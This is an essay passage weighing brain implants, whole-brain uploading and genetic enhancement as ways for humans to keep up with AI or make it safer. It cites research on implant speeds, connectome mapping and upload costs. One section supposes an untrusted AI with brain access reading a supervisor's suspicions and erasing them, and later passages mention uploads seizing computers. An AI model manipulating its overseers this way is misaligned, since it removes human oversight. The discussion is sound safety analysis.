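| BrainGate, typing (March 2026) | 2 | up to 22 | 1.6% for the faster typist |
| UC Davis, silent speech (June 2026) | 1 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, speech (October 2026) | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |

Accuracy has improved far more than speed. The San Francisco implant is still the fastest in the table, though it had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for ordinary conversation. These devices are very valuable for people who can't speak, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

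The brain-computer interfaces in the table decode attempted movements of the mouth or fingers, though headlines about them often mention reading thoughts. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026), for example, describes the third participant in Neuralink's trial as communicating by thinking words. Researchers know roughly where the brain controls mouth and finger movements, and they can collect practice data by asking the person to attempt a known sentence. Nobody has a comparable way to find someone's understanding of chemistry in the brain.

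### Writing to the brain

Putting information into the nervous system is further behind. One of the best recent results comes from a chip under the retina that stimulates surviving cells in the eyes of people who have lost their central vision. In a 2025 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Frank Holz and colleagues implanted it in 38 people. Of the 32 they tested a year later, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart than before. The chip has only 378 pixels, so it gives a blind person some useful sight but is much worse than a healthy eye. It also delivers information at the start of the visual system, where an image is still a pattern of light and dark that the brain has to interpret.

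Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, wants to do without electrodes. Its launch announcement in January 2026 proposed connecting with millions of neurons through molecules, and sending and receiving signals by methods such as ultrasound, with no implant in the brain tissue. These were research plans, not results. An alternative is worth looking for because the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or more than 60 million for each of Harrell's electrodes. An opinion piece in Newsday quotes a prediction that no electrodes will reach the brain broadly enough "in our lifetimes". It also reports that venture investment in neurotechnology reached $2.3 billion in 2025, up from $293 million a decade earlier, so we may soon learn whether the other methods work.

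### The bandwidth argument

Musk thinks people are already partly merged with their phones and computers, but that the connection is too slow. A computer can send a trillion bits in the time it takes someone to type a text message. On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018, he compared the connection to a tiny straw. He thinks an implant would make it fast enough for people to think together with an AI instead of slowly exchanging messages with it.

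Kurzweil's plan is bolder. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain will connect its upper layers to computers in the cloud, which would act as additional cortex. This would give people more brain to think with, as well as a faster way to send messages.

Information already reaches the brain quickly. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It points out that screens deliver words from the internet, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing them. A 100,000-word textbook downloads in less than a second but takes about seven hours to read, and most of that time goes into understanding the book by connecting it with what the reader already knows. To save that time, an implant would have to change the reader's beliefs and skills directly, and scientists are a long way from decoding the format in which brains store them. The format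 may also differ from one person to the next, since two people can learn the same chemistry from different examples and in a different order.

Kurzweil's extra cortex would face the same obstacle. A person's brain would have to pass half-formed ideas to the cloud and interpret what came back, so either engineers would need to know what the signals between parts of the cortex mean, or the brain would have to learn to use the new part by itself. The second possibility has some support, since practice did make the paralysed typist faster, but learning to send 30 kinds of finger movement is much simpler than learning to think with an extra cortex.

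Sending information out is slower, so Musk has a better case there. But a researcher who writes 1,000 words a day at 40 words a minute spends only 25 minutes typing, which is the most that even an infinitely fast implant could save. The rest of the day goes into working out what to write. Shulman therefore thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought, and adds that an AI trying to help would understand very well what people meant when they talked to it.

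### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to measure how fast people think. They measured speed in bits per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded, memorise strings of digits or play fast video games. The senses take in about a billion bits a second.

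By the same conversion, conversational speech carries about 13 bits a second, Neuralink's 75 words a minute about 6, and Harrell's average of 56 words a minute a little under 5. Card and colleagues measured his cursor control directly, at 2.9 bits a second. If thought itself runs at about 10 bits a second, a healthy person can already speak fast enough to keep up with it, so Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone.

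Other neuroscientists think the figure is too low. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body, such as the constant adjustments that keep someone upright. They are probably right about the brain as a whole. This doesn't help Musk's argument much, because controlling the body isn't what people want to merge with AI for.

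A more useful objection for him is that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, and people may have more in mind than they can quickly express. A witness who remembers a face may need an hour with a sketch artist to get it onto paper. An implant that could read the remembered face would save most of that hour, and an architect or a film director might find one just as useful. For these people, the connection is a bottleneck. But the implant would only help them express ideas they already had more quickly. It wouldn't help the architect think of a better building, and it would do little to help someone follow an AI's argument that is too long or difficult for them.

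Speeding up thought would require changing the brain itself. Shulman doubts that implants can change a brain much once it has finished developing, and editing adults' genes faces the same difficulty. If a connected computer does more of the thinking instead, the improvement is mostly in the computer rather than the person.

### Giving an AI access to a brain

An implant that connects people closely to an AI could also make the AI more dangerous. Shulman objects that people shouldn't give an AI they don't trust read-write access to human brains. If the AI can read a supervisor's brain well enough, it can find out what the supervisor suspects before they say anything, and if it can also write to the brain, it might remove the suspicion.

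The supervisor might not notice if an implant made a bad plan feel slightly more reasonable. Someone who reads a misleading report can reconsider it later or ask a colleague, but someone with the implant has no original feeling left to compare with the altered one, and a colleague with the same implant would be no help. Today's speech implants carry little of this risk because they only read attempted movements. The danger comes with the abilities that supporters of merging most want, such as direct access to beliefs and skills.

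This leaves a fairly narrow role for implants in AI safety. People shouldn't connect an AI to their brains unless they trust it, and if they trust it, they can just talk to it. An implant connected only to a simple, well-understood computer would avoid most of the problem, but it would also give up most of the intelligence the merger was supposed to provide.

Shulman can imagine a better use, where the leaders of the United States and China let each other's side verify that they are telling the truth about a treaty on advanced AI. That would require a device that reliably reads people's beliefs, even when they are trying to hide them. Existing speech implants depend on the user's cooperation, so a leader could still lie while using one.

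## Uploading people into computers

An implant leaves the brain as slow as it was. Uploading would avoid this limit by running the whole person as software, which people could copy, back up and move to a faster machine, unlike a living brain. That makes uploading the strongest candidate for keeping pace with AI. Michael Andregg, who runs a small San Francisco company called Eon Systems, promotes it on these grounds. His *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a future upload as a version of you that shares your values and can "keep up with AI", though the title greatly overstates what was achieved with the fly.

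### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a three-step plan. Researchers first scan a brain. With today's methods, that means preserving it with chemicals, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing them under a powerful microscope, so the person must already be dead or die in the process. Next, software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, and turns the pictures into a model of what connects to what and how each part responds. Finally, a computer runs the model, which sends commands to a simulated or robotic body and receives sights and sounds from it.

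A brain emulation has to do more than imitate a person's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might copy the writer's style very well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would remember the holiday, or know that it had forgotten, because it would reach its answers by the same internal steps as the writer's brain.

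Uploading a person requires a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both are right, the upload should be intelligent, even if nobody understands how intelligence works.

Nobody knows how detailed a brain emulation has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail. At level 4, each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels in the neuron's membrane, level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around it, and level 10 follows single molecules. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected to need a level between 4 and 6, but two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the structure and location of groups of proteins.

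Uploading works only if the brain's details stop mattering below some level. Programmers can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because only the ones and zeros matter. In turbulent water, however, the large movements depend on the small ones at every scale. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, uploading is not feasible.

Each extra level of detail needs far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that computers could run a human brain at level 4 by 2019 and at level 5 by 2033. The first date was a little early. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on whether uploads could make AI safer, reports that a 2024 project simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at about 1/120 of a real brain's speed. But it only tested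 the hardware and did not copy anyone's brain, because the data for that do not exist.

### What researchers have mapped

The largest brain anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. The first complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. That map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the first fly map and about 170 trillion synapses.

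The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Tracings need checking because software sometimes loses a branch of a neuron or joins two neurons together. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. AI is quickly reducing the cost of checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest software makes at least ten times fewer of the important errors, and that checking now costs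 about as much as imaging. The full cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Scanning will probably keep getting cheaper, because a preserved brain can be stored and many microscopes can scan it at once. Recording activity in a living brain is much harder. Nobody has simultaneously recorded 90% of any animal's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammal brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most of the neurons behave from how they look after death.

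### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon connected a brain model based on the first fly map to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Andregg announced "91% behavior accuracy". He said the brain model contained only the connections between neurons, their strengths (estimated by counting synapses), whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires.

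The brain model comes from research that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published with colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. The model is simple, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* Every neuron has identical properties, and one number, found by trial and error, scales the strength of every connection. Models of this kind have still correctly predicted how feeding and grooming circuits respond, so a fly's wiring evidently reveals a lot about its behaviour.

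The walking adds very little to that evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model merely switched on. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a tiny worm, with about 300 neurons, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. This fly walked too, so a simulated fly's walking is no evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain correctly. Shiu accepted that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

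Hobbyists have since connected the male fly map to video games. The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the fly had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw. The new map should be more useful to scientists, because it includes the nerve cord that carries signals between the brain and the body. Eon lacked that part and had to guess how the brain's commands reach the legs.

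Carboncopies wants researchers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is idle. For uploading, they would also have to check whether the model has the memories of one individual fly.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Scientists have had a complete map of the neural connections in the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but nobody has faithfully emulated its nervous system, so the size of the human brain cannot be the only obstacle to uploading people.

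A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily each neuron fires. Synapses that behave differently can look the same under an electron microscope, which shows their shapes but very few of their molecules. The brain also releases chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and a dead brain doesn't show which were active at a given moment.

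Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, conclude that scientists usually can't work out how neurons behave from their structure alone. Shiu is a co-author, so this criticism comes from within the field. They propose to measure how a living piece of brain tissue responds to signals and drugs, then preserve it and scan it in molecular detail. After doing this for hundreds of types of cell and synapse, they could train a program to predict the responses from the scan. The training data do not exist yet. They suggest starting with the retina, where the input is light and the output is easy to record, and say that their approach fails if it doesn't work even there.

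Learning may be the hardest part to reproduce. A connectome records the brain's connections at one moment, but a living brain adjusts its synapses over minutes and grows and removes them over weeks. Eon's fly has no rules for these changes, so it can't form long-term memories. A human emulation built the same way might behave sensibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it would not remember what you had just told it, so it could not do a week of research, let alone solve AI safety.

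An upload whose learning rules were only slightly wrong might be a different person. Sleep loss, antidepressants and small genetic differences all affect memory or emotion by changing the brain's chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that uploading a healthy person might produce one who is "effectively drunk or insane".

### How long it might take

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. The 2026 memo quotes a more detailed guess by Schons, who expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the latter could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. According to the memo, the first human emulation would probably be a generic brain that can't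 learn, rather than a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could speed up progress.

Advanced AI could speed up the work further. If it arrives before uploading, as Yudkowsky argued it would, it could take over the software and the design of experiments. It would still have to wait one to three months for each batch of neurons to mature in dishes, then test the method on mice, then slice and photograph a human brain. The memo's estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and tens of thousands of machines run in parallel, and more realistically over a year. Uploading is therefore a good example of a technology that people could leave to a friendly superintelligence, though it would be a poor way to keep up with AI if it became available only after AI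 had pulled ahead.

### A hundred copies at a hundred times human speed

Suppose that all these problems are solved and an excellent researcher agrees to upload. Her colleagues run a hundred copies of her, each thinking a hundred times as fast as she used to. Each copy does almost two years' thinking in a week, and together they do 10,000 years of work in a year. Backups protect them from accidents, and they can save their state on an unusually productive day and restart from it whenever they get tired.

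These copies would see AI improve slowly. AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which each copy would experience as 30 years. No drug, implant or genetic change could give people anything like that much time to react.

The copies would have limits. They all start with the same knowledge and blind spots, and none is cleverer than the original. A month-long experiment on living cells would keep each copy waiting for more than eight years of its own sped-up time.

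The hardware is a bigger problem. The memo estimates that storing the state of one person's synapses would fill the memory of about 20,000 H100s, a widely used type of AI chip. Andregg points out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but chips must perform an enormous number of steps for each moment of brain activity and keep exchanging the results. In the memo's design, the computer updates the whole brain every tenth of a millisecond of the upload's time. At a hundred times human speed, it would have a millionth of a second for each update, which is about how long a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back. The memo therefore predicts that uploads will run at no more than about five times human speed.

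If adding chips could somehow make uploads run faster, the hundred fast copies would need 200 million H100s, twice the memo's forecast for the whole world at the end of 2027. At five times human speed, a hundred copies would do 500 years of work in a year, and renting their chips for that year would cost about $35 billion. These figures are rough, many were calculated for the memo with an AI model, and chips designed for the purpose might do much better. But an upload's thinking would cost about $8,000 an hour, compared with $200 for a senior professional, so the estimate would have to be 40 times too high for an upload to be as cheap as the person.

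AI would also have every advantage that the uploads have. Engineers can copy it, back it up and run it faster. The two million chips that run a hundred uploads could run 125,000 to 250,000 copies of a leading AI model. Engineers can also redesign an AI and remove any part that doesn't help, whereas an upload has to keep doing whatever a brain does, including controlling a body it no longer has.

Suppose uploads and AI start out equally productive on the same chips, and engineers double what the AI can do per chip every year. Better chips help both equally. After ten years, the AI does about a thousand times as much as the uploads on the same hardware. The uploads could spend their extra time improving themselves, but improving the AI would be easier.

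*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn thought the comparison with horses and cars applied to uploads too. Another speaker at the same workshop, AI researcher Ben Goertzel, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI. Uploads could probably keep pace for longer than any other enhanced humans, but only until somebody builds a better kind of mind, and fast uploads would be well placed to build it.

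### The case for uploading people first

Some people who accept that AI would overtake uploads still want uploads first, because uploads could do the safety research. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of a race like the one for the atomic bomb, in which the United States was about four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in an AI race had the same lead and uploads that ran a thousand times faster than people, the uploads would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design careful safety measures. Without uploads, the leader might rush and neglect safety to stay ahead.

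*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) gives several more reasons. An upload begins with human values such as compassion, which engineers would have to specify or teach if they built a mind from scratch. Psychologists already know something about spotting dangerous people. A bad upload would be less dangerous than a bad superintelligence, because billions of people already have human-level minds and none of them has taken over the world. Uploads could also help train AI, since they could judge its behaviour much faster than ordinary people can.

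Salamon adds that developers could restart an uploaded person from the same saved state many times, to learn exactly how that person behaves before giving them dangerous work. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant observation, and admits that moral objections might rule out the practice. Uploads would also have more time to supervise AI. If a company trains a new model for three months, an upload running at a hundred times human speed would experience 25 years in which to watch for trouble.

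Having human values doesn't make someone safe, as Salamon acknowledged by showing a picture of marching soldiers. Eth expects people to choose unusually ethical candidates for the first uploads, but accepts that unethical people might find a way to upload themselves. Even a good candidate would be hard to predict from their behaviour in an ordinary life, because nobody has ever lived for centuries among copies of themselves with the power to decide the world's future.

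### Two dangerous steps instead of one

According to Eth's summary, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that uploads would only postpone the most dangerous moment, the arrival of AI designed from scratch. Such AI would eventually be more powerful than uploads, so people would have to survive its arrival anyway. People face the dangers of both if uploads come first, whereas AI that comes first and goes well can make the later arrival of uploads safe.

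Eth replies that uploads would make AI's arrival safer, which could more than offset the risk of creating them first. Suppose AI built by ordinary people has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the arrival of uploads has a 10% chance of causing one. Uploading people first is then better only if the uploads reduce the risk from AI to below about 22%. Four thousand years of careful work could plausibly do that. The case is less convincing if uploads run at only five times human speed, because a four-year lead would then give them just twenty years of work.

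Trying to build uploads may also help people build dangerous AI. Long before researchers can copy a whole person, they will have good models of single neurons, of learning and of some brain regions. AI companies could use these models to build neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom and Eth both consider the most dangerous kind. It would be as messy as a brain, and therefore hard to align, but it would not have any particular person's compassion. Eth draws safety as a J-shaped curve, in which AI gets less safe as it becomes more like a brain, until it is close enough to a real person to share that person's values. A project that gets most of the way to uploading and then stalls could leave the world with the least safe AI on that curve.

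To continue the example, suppose uploads would cut the risk from AI to 10%. Combined with the 10% risk from uploads themselves, the total risk is 19%. If neuromorphic AI has a 50% risk, then an uploading project is worse than doing nothing once it has more than about a 35% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first.

This could happen without anyone stealing the research. Andregg's own list of uses for emulation includes discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented". Builders who lack data on how neurons learn may also be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, adjusting the unknown parts until the model performs well. Kording and colleagues describe a fly model made this way and warn that it may stop working properly when the task changes. A human model with such gaps might act like the original person for half a minute, but less like them each week after that.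 Its makers could easily mistake it for an upload and trust it as one.

Supporters of uploading might answer that researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it works. Sandberg made a similar argument at the 2019 workshop, where he and the host concluded that emulation might not help AI much. That conclusion is more plausible for scanning than for the study of how neurons compute and learn, so someone worried about neuromorphic AI could fund only scanning. But uploading also requires the study of how neurons compute, which Salamon thought was the most likely bottleneck.

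Neuromorphic AI seems less of a worry than it did in 2017, because AI has come so far with little help from neuroscience. The 2026 memo estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring more advanced AI forward by only about a day. But the same progress in AI has hurt the plan to upload people first far more than it has helped, because ordinary AI is now decades ahead of uploading. The plan would need governments to halt AI development until uploads were ready.

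### Value drift and competition among copies

An upload who starts out kind may not stay that way. Value drift is an unintended change in what a mind cares about as it is modified, and uploads would be much easier to modify than living people. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that a change in one place causes trouble in another. But people could improve an upload they didn't understand by making a thousand slightly altered copies, testing them all and keeping the best one.

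The test would measure ability, so a change that made an upload better at mathematics but indifferent to other people would pass. Most random changes would do damage, and anyone willing to create and delete hundreds of damaged copies of themselves may not be someone to trust with the future. Tallinn imagined very capable uploads that had gained some other advantage by giving up part of their humanity.

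Uploads have one defence against this, which is to keep the original running so that it can examine each altered copy and refuse to go further. Eth expects uploads to be careful about changes because they would not want to become people they dislike. Checking each copy should work for small improvements, but once a copy is much cleverer than the original, the original will have the same difficulty judging it as people have judging an advanced AI.

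Competition could change the uploads' values even if nobody modified any of them. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Eth discusses, uploads become cheaper than human workers, and employers copy whichever ones make the most money. Suppose one upload in a thousand is willing to work without ever seeing a friend, and employers copy these uploads so much that their number grows 10% a month relative to the rest. After about six years, they would make up half of all uploads. Hanson expects the successful uploads to be smart, patient and careful, which would help with AI safety, but Eth notes that their employers might be under too much competitive pressure to pay for safeguards.

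Uploading could also create political dangers. Copies of one person might cooperate so well that they take over the available computers by buying or hacking them. A dictator could restart uploaded citizens from a backup whenever they began to have doubts. Governments could prevent much of this by limiting who may copy uploads, but only if they agreed on the limits and enforced them everywhere, as they would also have to do to control AI.

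### Would the upload be you?

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three things that people might want from an upload: that it could do a person's job and talk to their friends without anyone noticing a difference, that it would be conscious in the way that person was, and that it would be the same person, still alive.

An upload's behavior can't show whether it is conscious. If a woman says she is conscious, an accurate upload of her will say so too, because it reproduces whatever made her say it. The upload's claim would be true on one common view, that the right pattern of activity is enough for consciousness whatever it runs on, but false if Pearce is right that no digital computer can have a unified mind.

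Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. Suppose a clinic destroys Maria's brain while scanning it and starts two copies the next morning. Both remember arriving at the clinic, and both think they are Maria. They can't both be her, because they are now two people who could move to different cities, and neither has a better claim than the other. Perhaps Maria died, or perhaps strict identity matters less than people assume and it is enough that somebody carries on with her memories and plans. Sandberg and Bostrom pose the practical question of whether it would be rational for Maria, before the scan, to care about the upload's future as her own.

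The safety case for uploading doesn't depend on whether an upload is conscious or is really the original person. An upload that reasons and acts like a decent researcher would do the same useful work either way. Consciousness would make the plan harder to defend, because developers would be restarting and deleting somebody who could suffer. Andregg says he takes seriously the possibility that even his virtual fly has experiences, while Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

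Someone who wants to upload to live longer, or to keep pace with AI personally, needs the upload to be conscious and to be them. If it isn't conscious, nobody will experience the extra centuries. If it is conscious but is a different person, uploading has killed the original, and someone else with the same memories lives on. Asking people who had already uploaded would not settle the question, because they would all sincerely say that they had survived.

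## Enhancing people before superintelligence is built

The plan to upload people first has a biological version that doesn't need a computer able to run a brain. Governments would stop companies from building more capable AI while biologists produced people cleverer than anyone alive today. Those people would work out how to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built one, and they wouldn't need to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to do so.

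In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares, the plan's best-known supporters, call it one of several options that deserve investment and say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also say it can't run alongside AI development, because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve the problem in a hurry. Enhancement therefore wouldn't help if an AI breakthrough came in 2028 or 2032.

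### Clever enough to build the wrong machine

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, argued for a plan of this kind in 2011. He suggested that people below some minimum level of intelligence have almost no chance of building a friendly AI, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if the minimum for building an unfriendly one were the same. A friendly superintelligence can't be easier to build, because it has to be just as capable as an unfriendly one and also has to want the right things. Humans seem only just clever enough to build an unfriendly one, so we may not be clever enough to build a friendly one.

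Dai thought the risk of an accident would first rise and then fall as AI builders got smarter. The risk would be highest with people smart enough to build a dangerous AI but not smart enough to build a safe one. If making a friendly AI takes ten people with IQs of 200, everyone now working on one is in that group. Their work might even do harm, because their ideas would leak to less careful builders and because it is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build it.

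He proposed funding cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at John von Neumann's level, and trying to delay AI until they grew up. He thought that if the enhancement went wrong, the future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values.

One critic replied that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, so a species barely able to invent the windmill might still build a space shuttle if its civilization lasted long enough. Dai doubted this because shuttles need higher mathematics, and added that his argument assumed a limit of about a century. I think this is a bigger problem for the plan than it looks, because a halt gives people more time, which reduces their need for greater intelligence.

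Luke Muehlhauser raised a similar doubt in 2013, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He guessed that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140.

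He worried most that an enhancement that worked would spread, and that cleverer people would speed up the whole economy and all of science, including AI. He leaned, unhappily, towards thinking a slower world had a better chance. Safety researchers could avoid this by keeping the technique to themselves, but he thought that would be very hard. The one exception he could imagine was a treatment that also carried a 10% chance of cancer, which a few devoted people might accept and most AI researchers would not.

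A halt to AI development would remove much of the worry about speed, but it would make Muehlhauser's other estimate, of how long ordinary researchers would need to solve the problem, more important. Suppose the halt lasts 50 years and the first strongly enhanced people start work in year 35. If Muehlhauser's most hopeful figure is right, ordinary researchers would finish in year 50, so the enhanced people could save at most 15 years, and only if they solved the problem immediately. If ordinary researchers would need 150 years, or could never solve it, success might depend on the enhanced people.

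### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to build friendly AI before enhancing people, mainly because he did not expect strong enhancement to arrive in time. He also thought enhanced people could be dangerous, because one who was mad or evil might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He argued that engineers could give an AI wide safety margins, which evolution had not given the brain.

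By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope in technical work on alignment. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced in a post on April 1 that year, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that it was obvious humanity would not solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. In 2023 he was recommending work on human intelligence augmentation, and in 2025 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put halting AI ahead of augmentation.

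He still expects AI to arrive before enhanced people if companies keep working on it, so he thinks the halt has to come first. He also still thinks the first superintelligence has to be right, because a bad one would leave nobody to try again.

He did give up the idea that a small group of today's researchers could get it right in time. He also no longer expects AI to be a machine that its makers design and understand, as he did in 2008. Companies now grow AI by training it, so it lacks the safety margins he had counted in its favour. Enhanced people look better by comparison, especially since he and Soares now want only modest, gradual improvement. Someone one or two steps beyond von Neumann would still have a human brain and human emotions.

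The biggest change is political. In 2008 he thought that giving up a dangerous technology usually required everyone to agree, which he considered hopeless. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* now describes stopping as "not impossible" and perhaps not that hard. The rest of the plan depends on a halt being achievable. If a halt is as unlikely as he used to think, his old objection to waiting for enhanced people is as strong as it was.

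### Would cleverer people stop AI or speed it up?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, set out the arguments for and against the view that it would reduce the risk from AI in November 2025. In the first essay, published as tsvibt, he uses a reversal test, asking whether the risk would fall if everybody became less intelligent. He thinks it would not. Since it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the safest, he concludes that more intelligence probably reduces the risk.

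His second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, gives a fair answer to this. The present level of human intelligence might be special after all, because our laws and customs have adapted to people as they are. The sudden arrival of much cleverer people could weaken whatever ability we have to control dangerous technologies, even if a world that had always had such people would be safer.

He also expects cleverer people to see the danger sooner. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood can tell from the first thousand cases of a new disease when to be frightened. An AI researcher with as good an intuition for self-improving machines might stop working on them. Those who carried on would find it harder to stay cheerful if many plainly cleverer and better-informed people told them they were about to kill everyone. At present they can tell themselves that their critics don't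 understand the technology.

One argument against enhancing people before superintelligence is built is that it would speed up AI research that is hard to regulate. Some AI research scales up known methods, which requires money, chips and electricity. Some looks for new methods, which mainly requires ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Enhancement would speed up the second kind most, and regulators can hardly see it. They can find a data centre by its power consumption, but a few brilliant people working out ideas use too little power to be found that way.

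Regulation itself would speed up much less. Nearly all legislators would be unenhanced adults. Somebody has to explain the danger to them one at a time, and they need time to take it in and negotiate.

Alignment may also gain less from enhancement than the rest of AI research. A researcher who makes AI more capable can try an idea, see whether it works and combine it with other people's ideas, so thousands of fairly clever people can help. In alignment, the worst problems may appear only in machines too dangerous to build, and newcomers have to understand why earlier proposals failed before suggesting another. A few extraordinary people could help alignment a great deal, but many slightly cleverer people might not.

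Enhancement might not help even if it sped up work on dangerous and safe superintelligence equally. Suppose that, at today's level of ability, a dangerous superintelligence is 30 years away and a safe design is 60 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, the dangerous one arrives in 15 years and the safe design in 30. The dangerous one still comes first, and people have half as long to prevent it. If a halt stopped the dangerous work and only work on the safe design continued, doubling its speed would clearly help.

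Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't believe many of the arguments in his second essay, though some give him pause. The argument about ideas seems to me the most serious, because it applies even during a halt. The plan relies on governments being able to stop AI, and it would create people who are unusually good at the part of AI research that governments can't see.

### Would the enhanced people be safe?

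The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to make safe than AI. His essay *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) points out that humans want power and status, can lie and plan coups, and tend to become worse when they gain power. A company can read much of an AI's reasoning, pause the AI, restore an earlier version, or run a thousand copies through different tests, but nobody can do any of this to a person. A company also has to align only one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which it can then copy, while every enhanced child would be different.

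Choosing genes for good character would be a hard problem in its own right. Researchers know much less about the genes behind kindness than about those behind IQ, and each experiment would mean creating a person and waiting about 20 years to see the result.

Millidge adds that neuroscience good enough to give us real control over human brains might also be good enough for uploading, or for building AI on the brain's principles. There may be only a narrow range of futures in which biology reaches superhuman intelligence before computers do.

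*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that similar minds tend to have similar values. A child with some altered genes still grows up in a family, goes to school and learns the language and morals of the people nearby. We have a great deal of experience raising children and almost none raising AIs. Most people would not kill a stranger to get ahead. Enhanced people would also need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, so they would have little reason to make the planet unlivable.

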